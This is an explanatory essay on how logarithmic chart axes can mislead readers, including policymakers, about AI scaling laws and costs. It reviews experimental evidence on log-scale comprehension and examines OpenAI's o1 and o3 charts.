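# How logarithmic charts shape what policymakers believe about AI progress

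## How a logarithmic axis changes the picture

Researchers and artificial intelligence (AI) companies often use charts with a logarithmic axis to plot how fast AI systems improve and how much the improvement costs. On this axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. This changes the shape that a reader sees but not the data. A quantity that doubles every year appears as a straight line, but so does a test score that rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in spending, which is a case of diminishing returns. Critics such as the philosopher Toby Ord think that people draw wrong conclusions about AI from these straight lines. The mistake would matter most among policymakers, who have to act on charts that other people drew.

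Most of these charts involve *compute*, the amount of calculation that an AI system uses. A model uses compute during *training*, when it learns from data, and again during *inference*, when it answers a question or carries out a task. Performance usually means a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that links a model's performance to its compute, its size or the amount of data it learned from.

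### Equal amounts and equal multiples

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so 1 is as far from 2 as 2 is from 3. On a logarithmic (log) axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. The Pennsylvania Department of Health's *Arithmetic vs Logarithmic Line Charts*, a guide for people who publish health statistics, gives the example of the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, which is evenly spaced on a log axis because each number is twice the one before.

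A logarithmic axis places each number by its logarithm, the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number. The logarithms of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so these numbers are evenly spaced. The halfway point between 10 and 100 is about 32, though most people would guess 55, and 50 is about 70% of the way along. The small tick marks get closer together towards each power of 10. *Lesson 4*, part of a course by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), points out that the gap from 1 to 2 is wider than the gap from 2 to 3, and much wider than the gap from 8 to 9.

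A log axis also has no zero, because each step down divides the value by ten and the result never reaches zero. Whoever draws the chart therefore has to choose where the axis starts, and cannot follow the usual advice for honest charts, which is to start at zero.

Either axis of a chart can be logarithmic, or both, and the meaning of a straight line depends on which.

| Chart | Logarithmic axis | What a straight line means | Formula |
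|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Neither | Each step across adds the same amount | y = a + bx |
| Log-y | Vertical | Each step across multiplies the quantity by the same factor | y = a·bˣ |
| Log-x | Horizontal | Each equal gain costs a fixed multiple more | y = a + b·log x |
| Log-log | Both | Multiplying the input by one factor multiplies the output by another | y = a·xᵏ |

### Growth on a log-y chart

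A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles ten times reaches 1,024. On a chart 20 centimetres high with a linear vertical axis, the line climbs only about six millimetres over the first five doublings, then ten centimetres in the last one. A reader sees little change for a long time and then a sudden surge, although the growth rate is constant. On a logarithmic vertical axis, each doubling lifts the line by two centimetres, so the series appears as a straight line.

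The opposite case confuses people more. The CDC course has two imaginary countries, each with a million people. Country A gains 100,000 people a year and Country B grows by 10% a year. After one year their populations are identical, but after twenty, A has 3 million people and B has about 6.7 million. On a linear axis, A's line is straight and B's bends upwards. On a log axis, B's line is straight and A's flattens, because adding 100,000 people is 10% growth in the first year and only 3.4% in the last. So a line can flatten on a log-y chart even when the quantity it shows is still growing by the same amount every year.

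Scientists accept this oddity partly because a log axis keeps very large and very small values readable on the same chart. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. At that rate, a leading model from three years ago used less than 1% of the compute of today's. On a linear axis tall enough for today's models, that model and all older ones would be barely distinguishable from zero.

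A log axis also makes growth rates visible, since the slope of the line is the growth rate and a bend means that the rate has changed. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Canada in mid-March 2020, where a log-y chart made it easy to see that confirmed cases had grown tenfold in just over a week. Log axes allow fair comparison of percentage changes between large and small quantities as well. When the Pennsylvania Department of Health plotted cancer rates by age on a linear axis, the rates for men and women looked much the same until their late sixties, because the much higher rates among older people made differences at younger ages too small to see. On a log axis, younger women's rates were somewhat higher than younger men's.

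However, readers can no longer judge absolute amounts by eye. The same Pennsylvania guide warns that most people expect a level twice as high to be twice as great, and can be "badly misled" if they do not understand the comparison. It recommends log charts for technical audiences but advises against them in statistical reports for the general public.

### Cost on a log-x chart

The log axis can also run along the bottom of a chart. Suppose a model scores 20% on a benchmark at $1 per task, 40% at $10, 60% at $100 and 80% at $1,000. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. The last two columns of the table give each point's distance from the left edge of a chart 30 centimetres wide. The linear axis runs from $0 to $1,000 and the log axis from $1 to $1,000.

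| Score | Cost per task | Extra cost of the latest 20 points | Extra cost per point | Place on a linear axis | Place on a log axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 | – | – | 0.03 cm | 0 cm |
| 40% | $10 | $9 | $0.45 | 0.3 cm | 10 cm |
| 60% | $100 | $90 | $4.50 | 3 cm | 20 cm |
| 80% | $1,000 | $900 | $45 | 30 cm | 30 cm |

On the log cost axis, the four points are ten centimetres apart on a straight line, which gives the impression of steady progress with no end in sight. On the linear cost axis, three of the points fall within the first three centimetres and the fourth is at the far right, so the line rises steeply near the left edge and then slowly. The first 20-point gain, from 20% to 40%, costs $9 more per task, while the last, from 60% to 80%, costs $900 more.

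The formula behind the example is score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(cost). Doubling the spending always adds about six points, whether it goes from $1 to $2 or from $500 to $1,000. Near $1, the score rises at a rate of almost nine points per extra dollar; at $1,000, the rate is below one hundredth of a point per dollar. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit of input produces a smaller gain than the last. On the log-x chart, only the axis labels show this pattern.

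Ord proposed the name "log-x chart" in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), after OpenAI had introduced its o1 model with a pair of them. The technical names, "linear-log" and "log-linear", are easy to mix up. Ord argues that log-x and log-y charts err in opposite directions. A straight line on a log-y chart understates progress by making explosive growth look moderate. On a log-x chart, it overstates progress because the axis compresses costs that would otherwise run off the side of the page.

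Ord seems right about the impression a casual reader gets, but he goes a bit far in calling such charts rare in science. Pharmacologists routinely plot the response to a drug against the logarithm of the dose, and *A more holistic view of the logarithmic dose–response curve* (Wang, 2024) describes the practice as ubiquitous. So there is nothing improper about a logarithmic horizontal axis in itself. But pharmacologists have seen a great many dose curves and know what they look like, and the dose is seldom the main expense, whereas the horizontal axis of an AI chart often shows the main cost.

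Real data are also less tidy than the invented example. No score can pass 100%, so the line cannot stay straight for ever. Ord notes that benchmark curves on log-x charts tend to look straight between roughly 20% and 80% and to bend into an S-shape when the chart covers a wider range. A 20-point gain also does not always represent the same amount of progress. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* argues that the designer's choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, so an early 10-point gain may reflect quite different progress from a later one.

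The bigger complication is that a cost curve shows prices at a single moment. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. If every price in the example fell tenfold, the whole line would move ten centimetres to the left and the 80% score would cost $100 per task. The last 20 points would still cost a hundred times as much as the first 20-point gain, so the diminishing returns would remain. But it would also be wrong, and too pessimistic, to treat $1,000 per task as a lasting barrier.

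### Scaling laws on a log-log chart

The best-known scaling laws come from log-log charts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of widely varying sizes and measured their loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Loss fell as a power law (the last formula in the table of chart types) in compute, data and model size, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of more than ten million. A power law is a straight line on a log-log chart, with a slope equal to the exponent.

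For compute, that exponent was about 0.05, with loss falling as compute rose. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power of −0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, a factor of about a million, as Ord points out in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026).

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord observes that the vertical axes of the published charts cover only about half an order of magnitude, while the horizontal axes cover many. Both are stretched to fill the same box, so the steepness of the line on the page carries no information. If both axes used the same scale, a line running 30 centimetres across would drop by 1.5 centimetres.

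Even specialists need to be careful when fitting a straight line to losses on a log-log chart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the loss as L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is compute, data or model size, α is the exponent, and L∞ is a floor that the loss never gets below. Only the loss above the floor, L − L∞, gives a straight line. Fitting a line to the raw losses without subtracting the floor can underestimate the exponent by a factor of more than two, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026).

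An exponent of 0.05 can be read as good or bad news, depending on the question, and the two readings are compatible. Kaplan and colleagues stressed that performance improves smoothly and predictably with scale, and developers have since built much larger models on that expectation. Ord sees poor returns in the same lines, because steady gains require exponentially growing inputs. But loss is a technical measure, and Ord grants that the practical value of AI may scale much better than loss does. In the 2026 discussion, Ben West read OpenAI as arguing roughly that costs rise exponentially but so does the value of what the money buys. OpenAI's figures showed compute and revenue rising together, but Ord doubted that they proved this argument, since growing revenue might simply be paying for more compute. Changing the axis can't settle the dispute, because neither loss nor a benchmark score measures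 value.

### The claim about policymakers

People who misread these charts can err in different directions. An official who reads a log-y chart of capability as linear will think AI is improving more slowly than it is. If the same official reads a log-x chart of cost as linear in the same briefing, they will also think the gains are cheaper than they are.

For logarithmic charts to shape what policymakers believe and do about AI in this way, four things have to be true.

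1. **Policymakers see these charts.** Bengio and colleagues wrote for policymakers, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, and they chart training compute, inference compute and the length of tasks that AI can complete, all of which researchers commonly plot on log axes.
2. **Readers misread them.** In the experiment in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people read the small tick marks on a log axis as if they were linear, although the log axis also helped them to predict growth.
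3. **Policymakers misread them too.** Officials have advisers and some have technical training, but training is no guarantee: *How People Understand Risk Matrices* cites a survey in which 56% of ecologists correctly interpreted log-log graphs, against 93% for linear ones.
4. **The misreading changes beliefs and decisions.** It may not: when Sevi and colleagues showed linear or log charts of COVID-19 cases to Canadians in a survey of 2,500, the choice of axis made essentially no difference to support for confinement.

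## Experiments on reading logarithmic axes

Many of the experiments on logarithmic axes date from the COVID-19 pandemic, when newspapers and health agencies published charts of cases and deaths with both linear and logarithmic vertical axes. Some researchers concluded that the log axis misleads the public, while others concluded that it corrects an older and more persistent mistake about growth. The log axis makes it harder to describe what a chart already shows but often easier to judge where a curve is heading, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

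### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it multiplies at a steady rate. Psychologists have studied it at least since Wagenaar and Sagaria's *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), and have found it with both numbers and graphs. People tend to extrapolate exponentially but with too small an exponent, according to *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021). The error compounds over time. If cases of a disease grow by 30% a day, they multiply almost fourteenfold in ten days, while someone who assumes 20% will expect a sixfold rise.

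People are also overconfident about their estimates, and experience with growing quantities does not seem to help much. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that mathematical training made no difference, but *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found smaller errors among people who knew more mathematics. Instruction and immediate feedback have reduced the bias in experiments, and so has describing growth by its doubling time instead of its percentage rate.

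Part of the difficulty is recognizing that growth is exponential. *Intuition and exponential growth* lists three misconceptions that make this harder: that all growth is either linear or exponential, that "exponential" means growing without limit, and that exponential growth is always very fast. Someone who expects exponential growth to be fast may overlook a slow case until the quantity has become large.

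A log axis should make exponential growth easier to extrapolate, because it turns the curve into a straight line and people are good at extending straight lines. When Ciccione and colleagues asked 521 people to extrapolate trends in scatterplots, their extrapolations of linear trends were precise and largely unbiased. But a reader who extends the line correctly still has to read the axis to work out what number the line has reached.

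### Reading values and changes

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) ran the largest test of whether people can read a logarithmic axis, reported in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. In April 2020 they showed 2,074 US residents a chart of American COVID-19 deaths, randomly assigning 1,087 to a version with a logarithmic vertical axis and 987 to a linear one. Almost two-thirds of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree. Among other things, they asked participants whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April.

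In the group shown the log chart, 41% answered correctly, compared with 84% in the group shown the linear chart. These percentages come from the paper's logit regression without control variables, where the coefficients give the odds of a correct answer. The constant for the log group is −0.378, so its odds are e^−0.378, or about 0.69 to 1. The linear chart adds 2.021 to the exponent.

The researchers then asked a similar question about an invented "infection Z", so that nobody could answer from knowledge of the news. By the same calculation, 10% answered correctly with the log chart and 92% with the linear one. Random guessing would have scored far higher than 10%, so most people in the log group were making a systematic error, probably taking the bigger vertical step for the bigger increase. On a log axis, a rise from 1,000 to 4,000 deaths takes up more height than a rise from 4,000 to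 10,000, although it adds only half as many deaths. Knowledge of the news probably explains part of the better score on the real data, though the charts for the real and invented data also differed.

People make a related mistake when reading values between the labels. Heckler, Mikula and Rosenblatt (2013), in *Student accuracy in reading logarithmic plots*, tested and interviewed second- to fourth-year university engineering students. Most had trouble reading values correctly from simple log graphs. They often treated the scale as linear without realising it, and were also confused by values below 1, where the exponents are negative.

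*Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), which found this tick-mark mistake alongside better predictions, describes an experiment in which the same people did both kinds of task. The participants were 95 students in Vilnius, about half studying foreign languages and half computer science. Each saw a line chart of invented daily COVID-19 cases in Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland, with either a linear or a log vertical axis. The table gives the share of correct answers to the four multiple-choice questions.

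| Question | Linear axis | Log axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| Did Spain's daily cases rise more between days 4 and 5 or between days 6 and 7? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change from day 3 to day 7? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

For the question about day 6, the point on the log chart lay halfway between the labels 100 and 1,000. The right answer was 300, but many students chose 500. The computer science students made this mistake more often than the language students (62% against 31%), but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. The computer science students were also more confident in their answers.

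Professional scientists have similar trouble with log axes. The figures of 93% and 56% for ecologists come from *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America. Of the 988 who responded, 623 completed the survey. Each respondent saw graphs with either two linear axes or two log axes. The 93% and 56% are for an overall measure, and the gap was much wider on some items, such as 86% against 9%. These ecologists should have been used to log axes, since 22% of papers in the journal *Ecology* in 2015 had at least one.

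An earlier conference abstract by Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2017), *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers*, reports results by question. The survey asked about rabbit and chipmunk populations at different distances from the edge of a habitat. Nearly everyone could tell whether a population rose or fell on either scale. But 86% could identify which population changed more steeply on a linear scale, compared with 32% on a log scale. On the linear scale, 91% could tell whether the change was accelerating, constant or decelerating, compared with only 30% on the log scale, which is about the same as guessing among the three answers.

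The question about acceleration matters most for AI, because diminishing returns are a kind of deceleration. Scaling laws usually appear on log-log charts, and a reader who mistakes a straight line on one for constant improvement will miss that each additional unit of compute yields a smaller improvement. The 30% may exaggerate the problem a little, since some respondents saw tables instead of graphs, and some saw scales labelled with logarithms (−1, 0, 1) instead of ordinary numbers (0.1, 1, 10). Even so, the gap is very large, and the respondents work with data.

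*Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, Menge's account of the project, adds that the ecologists' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them. The team also found no differences by age, gender or career stage. A journal rejected an earlier version of the paper partly because a referee misread its log axes and thought that distances of 1 to 100 metres went up to 10 to the power of 100.

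Using an AI system to read logarithmic charts would not be a safe alternative. In *PlotGround* (2026), a benchmark of chart reading, models generally recognised a log axis but often failed to convert a position between two labels into the right number, and they tended to report the nearest labelled tick.

Recent work suggests that log scales may not even be the best way to show ratios. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) compared a log scale with three other designs for showing values of very different sizes. People read single values about equally well with all four, but two of the alternatives worked better than the log scale for estimating how many times larger one value was than another. Numeracy and familiarity with log scales had little or no correlation with performance. *Beyond Log Scales* (Batziakoudi, Rey and Fekete, 2025) also challenges the habit of using log scales to show such values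 to the general public.

### Judging where a curve is heading

In the last row of the Vilnius table, by contrast, students did better with the log chart. The invented Czech outbreak was large, like Spain's, but had started later. On the linear chart, its early, low curve resembled Finland's small outbreak, and 40% of the students expected it to follow Finland's path. On the log chart, students could see that the Czech line was climbing like the Spanish one just by comparing slopes, without reading any numbers from the axis.

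The students also estimated how many new cases the Czech Republic would have on day 10. The right answer was 640. With the linear chart, the language students guessed 282 on average and the computer science students 414, both underestimates typical of exponential growth bias. With the log chart, both groups guessed too high. The log axis helped students with the direction of the curve but did not make their estimates accurate.

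Hutzler and colleagues found that people made more accurate estimates from log charts, under favorable conditions. They recruited 122 volunteers through social media in April 2020 and first explained log scales to them. Each volunteer then saw 20 charts of the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and had up to two minutes per chart to estimate the number of cases on day 30. The true answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. The researchers varied the average daily growth rate (from 31% to 38%), the type of vertical axis and how far it extended.

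At the slowest growth rate, estimates from the log charts were close to the truth, and at 31% and 34% they were clearly better than those from the linear charts. At faster rates, the advantage depended on the height of the axis. A linear axis running up to 10,000 made the early growth look tiny and led to the worst underestimates, while one running only to 1,000 did about as well as the log charts in most comparisons. The range of a log axis made no difference, which helps when one chart has to show both a new outbreak and an advanced one. Experiments on truncated axes test more directly how the range of an axis affects readers.

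In the dissertation *Human perception of exponentially increasing data displayed on a log scale*, Robinson (2022) found much the same division between tasks. People clearly underestimated fast exponential growth when forecasting on a linear axis, and a log axis improved their forecasts. In a separate study of graph comprehension, participants estimated large values less accurately on the log scale, partly because they rounded and anchored on convenient numbers.

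Another experiment in the same series tested perception alone. Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024), in *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data*, showed 311 people sets of 20 small graphs, in which 19 followed the same growth curve and one followed a curve with a different bend. People found the odd one out in 65.3% of trials on the log scale and 47% on the linear scale. The log scale made slight differences easier to see, but the linear scale was better when a moderately bent curve sat among nearly straight ones. The participants took part in 2022, and the journal version came out in March 2025.

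Other results are evidence against using log axes for forecasting. Romano and colleagues asked participants to forecast total US deaths a week ahead, which turned out to be 54,256, and compared their answers with a statistical model's. Their coefficients imply that about 30% of the log group and 41% of the linear group gave a figure inside the model's 95% range. The log group also predicted more deaths than the linear group.

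The log group's higher forecasts may come from the same mistake that makes people read 300 as 500. On the day of the experiment, the United States had 39,014 deaths, which is 59% of the way from the 10,000 label to the 100,000 label on a log axis. Anyone who assumes even spacing will read it as about 63,000. A forecast that starts from 63,000 is bound to be too high, even if the reader expects the curve to flatten.

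That can't be the whole explanation, though. *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (Ryan and Evers, 2020) found that log charts increased forecasting errors without consistently shifting forecasts up or down. In one study, 266 people forecast real case counts for four countries, and in another, 403 people did so for an invented country. The log chart raised the average error by about 14,000 cases with the real data and 900 with the invented data. It led to more overestimates with the real data and fewer with the invented data. Most forecasts were too low on both linear and log charts.

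These two studies also call for caution because the statistical tests that Ryan and Evers registered in advance showed no significant difference between the axes. Registering tests guards against picking whichever analysis gives a striking result. Ryan and Evers argued that the registered tests had left in obvious outliers and wasted information by treating each forecast separately, so they used another method. The effect is probably still real, since a later study with 891 people found larger errors on log charts for all four countries it covered. In another test, 384 people ranked three countries by growth rate. The log chart did not help them, although its slope shows the growth rate directly.

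Log axes help people make predictions when they can answer from the shape of a line, especially if someone has explained the scale first. The advantage shrinks or reverses when people have to convert a position into a number. An official looking at a chart of AI capability with a logarithmic y-axis can therefore judge which of two systems is improving faster more reliably than how large next year's gain will be.

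### Worry and support for policies

Romano and colleagues concluded that misreading a chart changes what people want done, because changing the axis altered people's worry and their policy preferences. They asked about worry and policy before testing comprehension, so that the test would not prompt people to study the chart more carefully than they would in a newspaper. But their regressions support this conclusion much more weakly than they support the findings on comprehension.

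The table shows the estimated effect of seeing the linear chart instead of the log one. A positive number means the linear chart raised the answer. The effect on the reopening date is in days, and the other effects are in log-odds. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the axis had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

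| Outcome | Effect without controls | Effect with all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about the health crisis | 0.14 (p = 0.08) | 0.33 (p = 0.04) |
| Support for closing businesses | 0.04 (p = 0.62) | −0.42 (p = 0.01) |
| Days until businesses reopen | 2.3 (p = 0.46) | 14.7 (p = 0.04) |
| Likelihood of wearing a mask | 0.003 (p = 0.97) | −0.35 (p = 0.03) |
| Support for a tax to pay for masks | −0.02 (p = 0.78) | 0.31 (p = 0.05) |

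Without controls, none of the five effects is significant, and those on closing businesses and wearing masks are close to zero. The effects appear only after the researchers adjust for other variables. Adjusting for age or education is harmless because a chart cannot change them. But the researchers also adjust for whether people understood the charts, how confident they were and how good their forecasts were. They measured all three after showing the chart, which could have affected them, so adjusting for them could bias the results.

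This matters because random assignment makes the two groups alike only at the start. Controlling for the infection Z question means comparing people who gave the same answer. Nine in ten people in the linear group got it right, so those who did are typical of that group. The one in ten who got it right with the log chart are probably unusually good with numbers, and may also differ in their views about the pandemic. Comparing these two sets of people no longer isolates the effect of the chart.

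The reopening date shows how this can create an effect. With all controls, the linear chart adds 14.7 days, but a correct answer about infection Z subtracts 15.9. Since correct answers were 82 percentage points more common in the linear group, this variable lowers that group's average by about 13 days. That leaves a difference of less than two days, close to the raw difference of 2.3. The linear chart may have had two opposite effects that cancelled out, but random assignment establishes only that the two groups wanted businesses to reopen at about the same time.

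In *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) called on the media and government agencies to use linear charts. Their comprehension results are a good reason to do so, but the effects on policy preferences are not.

The weak raw effects fit with the Canadian survey of 2,500 people by Sevi and colleagues, in which the choice of axis did not affect support for confinement. A third group, which saw no chart, gave essentially the same answers. The charts also did not affect when people expected to go back to work. However, 54% of respondents rated their support for confinement 10 out of 10, which left little room for a chart to raise it. Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds or seen plenty of charts of both kinds. The researchers did not ask respondents what the charts showed, so the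 survey is not evidence that people understood them.

Ryan and Evers did find effects on attitudes. In one study, 265 people rated how fast the virus was growing in four countries on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.3 with linear charts and 4.48 with log charts. The effects were smaller for perceived threat (5.85 against 5.67) and support for strict measures (5.42 against 5.16). In the study with 891 people, ratings on all these questions were lower with log charts, and this time the results held up under the preregistered analysis.

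The results probably differ because people were judging different things. Ryan and Evers asked about several countries, most of them foreign, right after showing a chart of each. Romano and Sevi asked people about their own lives and their own government's policy in the middle of a crisis, when they had much more information than a single chart. In Ryan and Evers's studies, the axis most affected how fast people thought the virus was growing. In the study with 265 people, it had no detectable effect on whether Americans planned to wear masks or keep their distance, but it did affect answers to a differently worded question in the larger study. A single chart may therefore sway an official's view of an unfamiliar AI benchmark more than their view of a policy they have debated for months, but these experiments did not test that.

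### Training

Explaining the log axis helped the Vilnius computer science students more than the language students. After the first round of questions, the students saw two slides, which explained that each label on the log axis was ten times the one before and that the small tick marks were unevenly spaced. They then answered the same questions again. When asked how many cases Spain had on day 6, the computer science students improved from 35% correct to 89%, and the language students from 50% to 58%. When asked when cases had risen more, both groups started at 42% correct, and the computer science students reached 96% and the language students 73%.

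Mathematical education had made no significant difference before the slides, so it seems to have helped mainly by making the explanation easier to understand. The numbers are rough, with only about two dozen students of each subject per axis. The researchers also added labels and gridlines to the second set of charts and had no comparison group that didn't see the slides, so some of the improvement may come from the better charts or from reading such charts a second time.

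The evidence that practice helps is firmer. Heckler and colleagues assigned engineering students 10 to 20 minutes of online homework exercises several times in a semester. These students became much more accurate than a control group that had not practised, and they still had the skill a month later.

A short explanation helped the general public less. Ryan and Evers showed 739 people either a video of under two minutes about log scales or an unrelated one about painting. The video about log scales reduced the difference between responses to the log and linear charts but did not remove it. In another study, only 43% of participants could identify the main feature of a log graph at the end, even though the researchers had explained both kinds of graph. A one-sentence explanation under a chart in a policy briefing is unlikely to work better.

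### Charts with a log horizontal axis

All these experiments with growth curves put the log scale on the vertical axis. Menge and colleagues put it on both axes. They had also wanted to test charts with only one log axis, either horizontal or vertical, but dropped the idea to keep the survey manageable. None of the studies described here tested people on charts with a log scale on only the horizontal axis.

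The tick-mark mistake probably carries over, since the spacing is the same in both directions. A reader who assumes even spacing will overestimate a system's cost when it lies between two labels. But the same reader will assume that equal distances represent equal amounts of money, and so miss the rising cost of each step. These mistakes have opposite effects, and only an experiment could show which affects a reader's overall impression more.

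It is less clear whether the advantage in extrapolation would carry over to log-x charts of cost. On a log-y chart of growth over time, extending the line shows where the trend leads if it continues. Time passes without anyone paying for it, but moving along a cost axis requires someone to spend more. A reader who extends the line easily may correctly predict the next gain in the score without noticing that it requires ten times the money.

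## Charts that put cost on a logarithmic axis

OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024 with two charts side by side. The vertical axis of each showed the model's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for high-school students. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, and showed training compute in one chart and inference compute in the other. The points rose in roughly straight lines. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord quotes OpenAI's caption: "o1 performance smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute".

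The caption is true, but Ord complains that many people got excited because they overlooked the logarithmic x-axis and the exponentially growing compute behind the steady gains. OpenAI also left the numbers off that axis, so readers could not work out how much more compute each gain took.

A developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but someone has to pay for inference every time the model runs. Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that inference accounted for most of the initial gain from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. He plotted one such model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems against the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it wrote, and the points again formed a straight line on a log axis.

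### What one more point costs

The general formula for such a line is score = a + b × log₁₀(cost), where b is the number of points gained when the cost rises tenfold. In the invented example from earlier, a and b were both 20. To gain one more point, the logarithm of the cost has to rise by 1/b, which means multiplying the cost by 10^(1/b), whatever the value of a. With b = 20, that factor is about 1.122, so each additional point adds about 12.2% to what the user already spends, which is $1.22 at $10 per task and $122 at $1,000 per task.

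A lower b makes each additional point more expensive. With b = 10, the next point requires 26% more spending, and with b = 5 it requires 58% more. As with the scaling-law charts, readers can't reliably judge b from how steep the line looks, so they need numbers on both axes.

Spending more can still make sense even as each additional point gets more expensive. Suppose each point is worth $50 per task to a user of the invented system. The user should keep spending until the next point costs $50, which happens at about $410 per task and a score of 72%. If each point were worth $100, the sensible budget would double to $820, but the score would rise only to 78%.

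### The comparison with repeated sampling

Ord also calls exponentially rising costs the signature of brute force, which means trying the most basic approach over and over. Computer scientists often treat such costs as a sign that a problem is intractable, or at least that the current approach is. Ord's example of brute force with language models is *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). *Large Language Monkeys* ran models tens, hundreds or thousands of times on each problem in several mathematics and programming benchmarks, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

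Basic probability explains the shape of their curves. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Ten attempts then have about a 10% chance of including a right answer, a hundred have a 63% chance, and a thousand almost always include one. Plotted against the number of attempts on a log axis, the chance of success forms an S-curve. A problem with a 0.1% chance per attempt has the same curve, shifted one power of ten to the right. Benchmarks mix problems of many difficulties, and if those difficulties are spread fairly evenly on a log scale, each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly the same number of solved problems. The combined curve therefore has a long straight stretch, even though the model itself does not change between attempts.

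OpenAI's o1 lines had much the same shape, so a reader could not tell from the chart whether o1 was doing anything cleverer than trying repeatedly. Ord guessed that o1 was doing something cleverer, because otherwise it probably would not have taken so long to develop, but he found little evidence for this in the published data.

Ord's point about the chart seems right, but the comparison with repeated sampling is a bit unfair to o1. As Ord acknowledges, repeated sampling is useful only where someone can easily check which attempt is correct. A model, like a student in a contest, has to submit an answer without knowing whether it is right. If o1 could match repeated sampling's curve without a checker, that would already be a real advance. Parallel lines on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis also don't mean that two systems are equally efficient, because one may cost a hundred times as much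 as the other to reach the same score.

### The o3 result on ARC-AGI

Three months after o1, OpenAI announced results for a preview of its successor, o3, on a benchmark of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Two people who tried the private puzzles in the original version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%.

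ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published the scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The o3 preview solved 75.7% of the puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024. The best o1 result on the accompanying chart, which has a logarithmic x-axis, was 32%. Many people concluded that AI had gone from failing the benchmark to roughly human performance in three months.

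In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord objected that nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost. The cheaper o3 run used more than ten times as much compute as the cheap version of o1, and the expensive run used more than 1,000 times as much. A thousandfold difference takes up only three tenfold steps on a log axis. Because the costs did not overlap, the chart could not establish how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from higher spending. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which it had not done with o1.

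If one joins up the points for each model, o3 seems to follow a higher line than o1, and Ord did not deny that it was better. But Ord wanted to see stronger progress, either a curve that levels off at a higher score or one with a steeper slope. A steeper slope matters because it reduces the multiple by which cost must rise for each equal gain in score. Ord's example is alpha-beta pruning, a method that lets a game-playing program skip moves it doesn't need to examine. The computation required still grows exponentially with how far ahead the program looks, but the exponent halves, so the slope on a log-x chart doubles.

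ARC Prize saw the same data as a breakthrough and denied that it was a product of brute force, because no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to such scores. Both views can be correct. A new model may reach scores that older ones could not reach at any price, while each further point remains very expensive. In the two o3 runs, a 172-fold increase in compute raised the score by 11.8 points, or roughly 5.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, one more point above 87.5% would have raised the cost by 55%, or about $2,500 per puzzle. This is only an illustration, since two runs are too few to determine a curve, and curves flatten near 100%.

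The positions of the two points were also uncertain, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3 at the time. ARC Prize estimated the cost from the prices of other models and revised its estimate twice.

| Basis of the estimate | Six attempts per puzzle | 1,024 attempts per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, December 2024 | about $20 | about $3,000 |
| Price of o1-pro, March 2025 | about $200 | about $30,000 |
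| Price of o3-pro, December 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |

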